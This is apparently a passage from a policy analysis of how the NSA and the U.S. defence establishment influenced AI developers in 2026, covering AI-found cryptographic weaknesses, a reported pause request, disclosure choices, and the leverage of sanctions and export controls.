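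The companies had raised the matter first. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks had been under way since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's AI testing centre that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

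*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA pushed back on 8 December on the reports that it had asked for a pause. VandeHei attributes the request to the administration, so another office may have made it. The NSA may also have asked for something it would not call a pause. Outsiders can't tell which without a published letter.

In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

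They did not mention a request to pause or announce a pause. They said they still test their models' cryptographic abilities, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This reads like polite disagreement with a pause, though a company could have stopped some of the work and continued the rest.

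The companies did make other changes:

- They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.
- They withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.
- They began strengthening safeguards so that their commercial and internal models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.
- They moved the switch of their own systems to the new standards forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

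Anthropic had been much more open in the summer. On 28 July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. The later turn to secrecy need not be due to the NSA. The July attacks affected no system in use, whereas the later findings concern cryptography that people rely on today, and a careful researcher would normally withhold details of that kind until users had time to protect themselves.

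The NSA's influence was clearest on publication, because the companies say they consulted the government about it. The stronger safeguards could matter more, because they apply to commercial models and a civilian security researcher may get more refusals. If the NSA asked for them, a defence agency has changed a product that the public uses, which the CDAO's agreements have not clearly done. The companies also had their own reasons to add the safeguards, since neither would want criminals to use its model to hack a bank.

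The request also differed from most of the department's other demands, because the NSA reportedly wanted slower research and tighter control, while Hegseth wanted faster delivery and fewer limits. The companies have more reason to listen to the NSA on this subject than to a procurement office, because it employs many of the country's best cryptographers. Its request also carries weight even if it never mentions a penalty, because the companies know the government can block their models. VandeHei writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime".

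### A small customer with large sanctions

One reading of the evidence is that defence is a small customer with little influence over developers. The revenue comparison supports this for every provider except perhaps xAI. OpenAI and Google changed their rules when they had commercial reasons to do so, and Anthropic kept growing after it refused defence demands. The armed forces mostly receive slightly adapted versions of civilian products.

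The other reading is that the customer is small but its sanctions affect the developer's whole business. Fortune (2026) took this view in June, just after the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models. It described this as the second time the government had blacklisted the company, and said investors had to consider that officials were willing to "switch off its flagship product overnight".

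A small customer can still frighten a company if it can impose sanctions. Suppose that refusing a term would lose a provider $100 million a year, and that sanctions would cost it $2 billion, a low estimate of the "multiple billions" that Anthropic feared. Even a 5% chance of sanctions would then have an expected cost of $100 million, as much as a year of the contract at its ceiling. Before February 2026, most companies would probably have put that chance close to zero. The courts have reduced the danger but not removed it. Anthropic won its first order 17 days after suing but later lost the other case, and a company could lose customers even in a few weeks.

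Nobody has threatened a provider with a designation for delivering a model late, so providers that meet requests for speed or for agents do so mainly for revenue and the hope of later sales. Fear of a designation matters more when a company openly refuses a term that the Defense Secretary cares about.

It is much harder to show that fear has made other providers give in. OpenAI reached its agreement on the day of the ban on Anthropic, so it must have negotiated much of the deal beforehand, and it obtained stronger limits three days later. Google accepted its terms in late April, by which time every provider knew what had happened to Anthropic, but it had been moving towards military work for years. A company that gives in early also leaves no public dispute to study. Drafts of Google's contract from before and after 27 February would be the best evidence, but neither side has released them.
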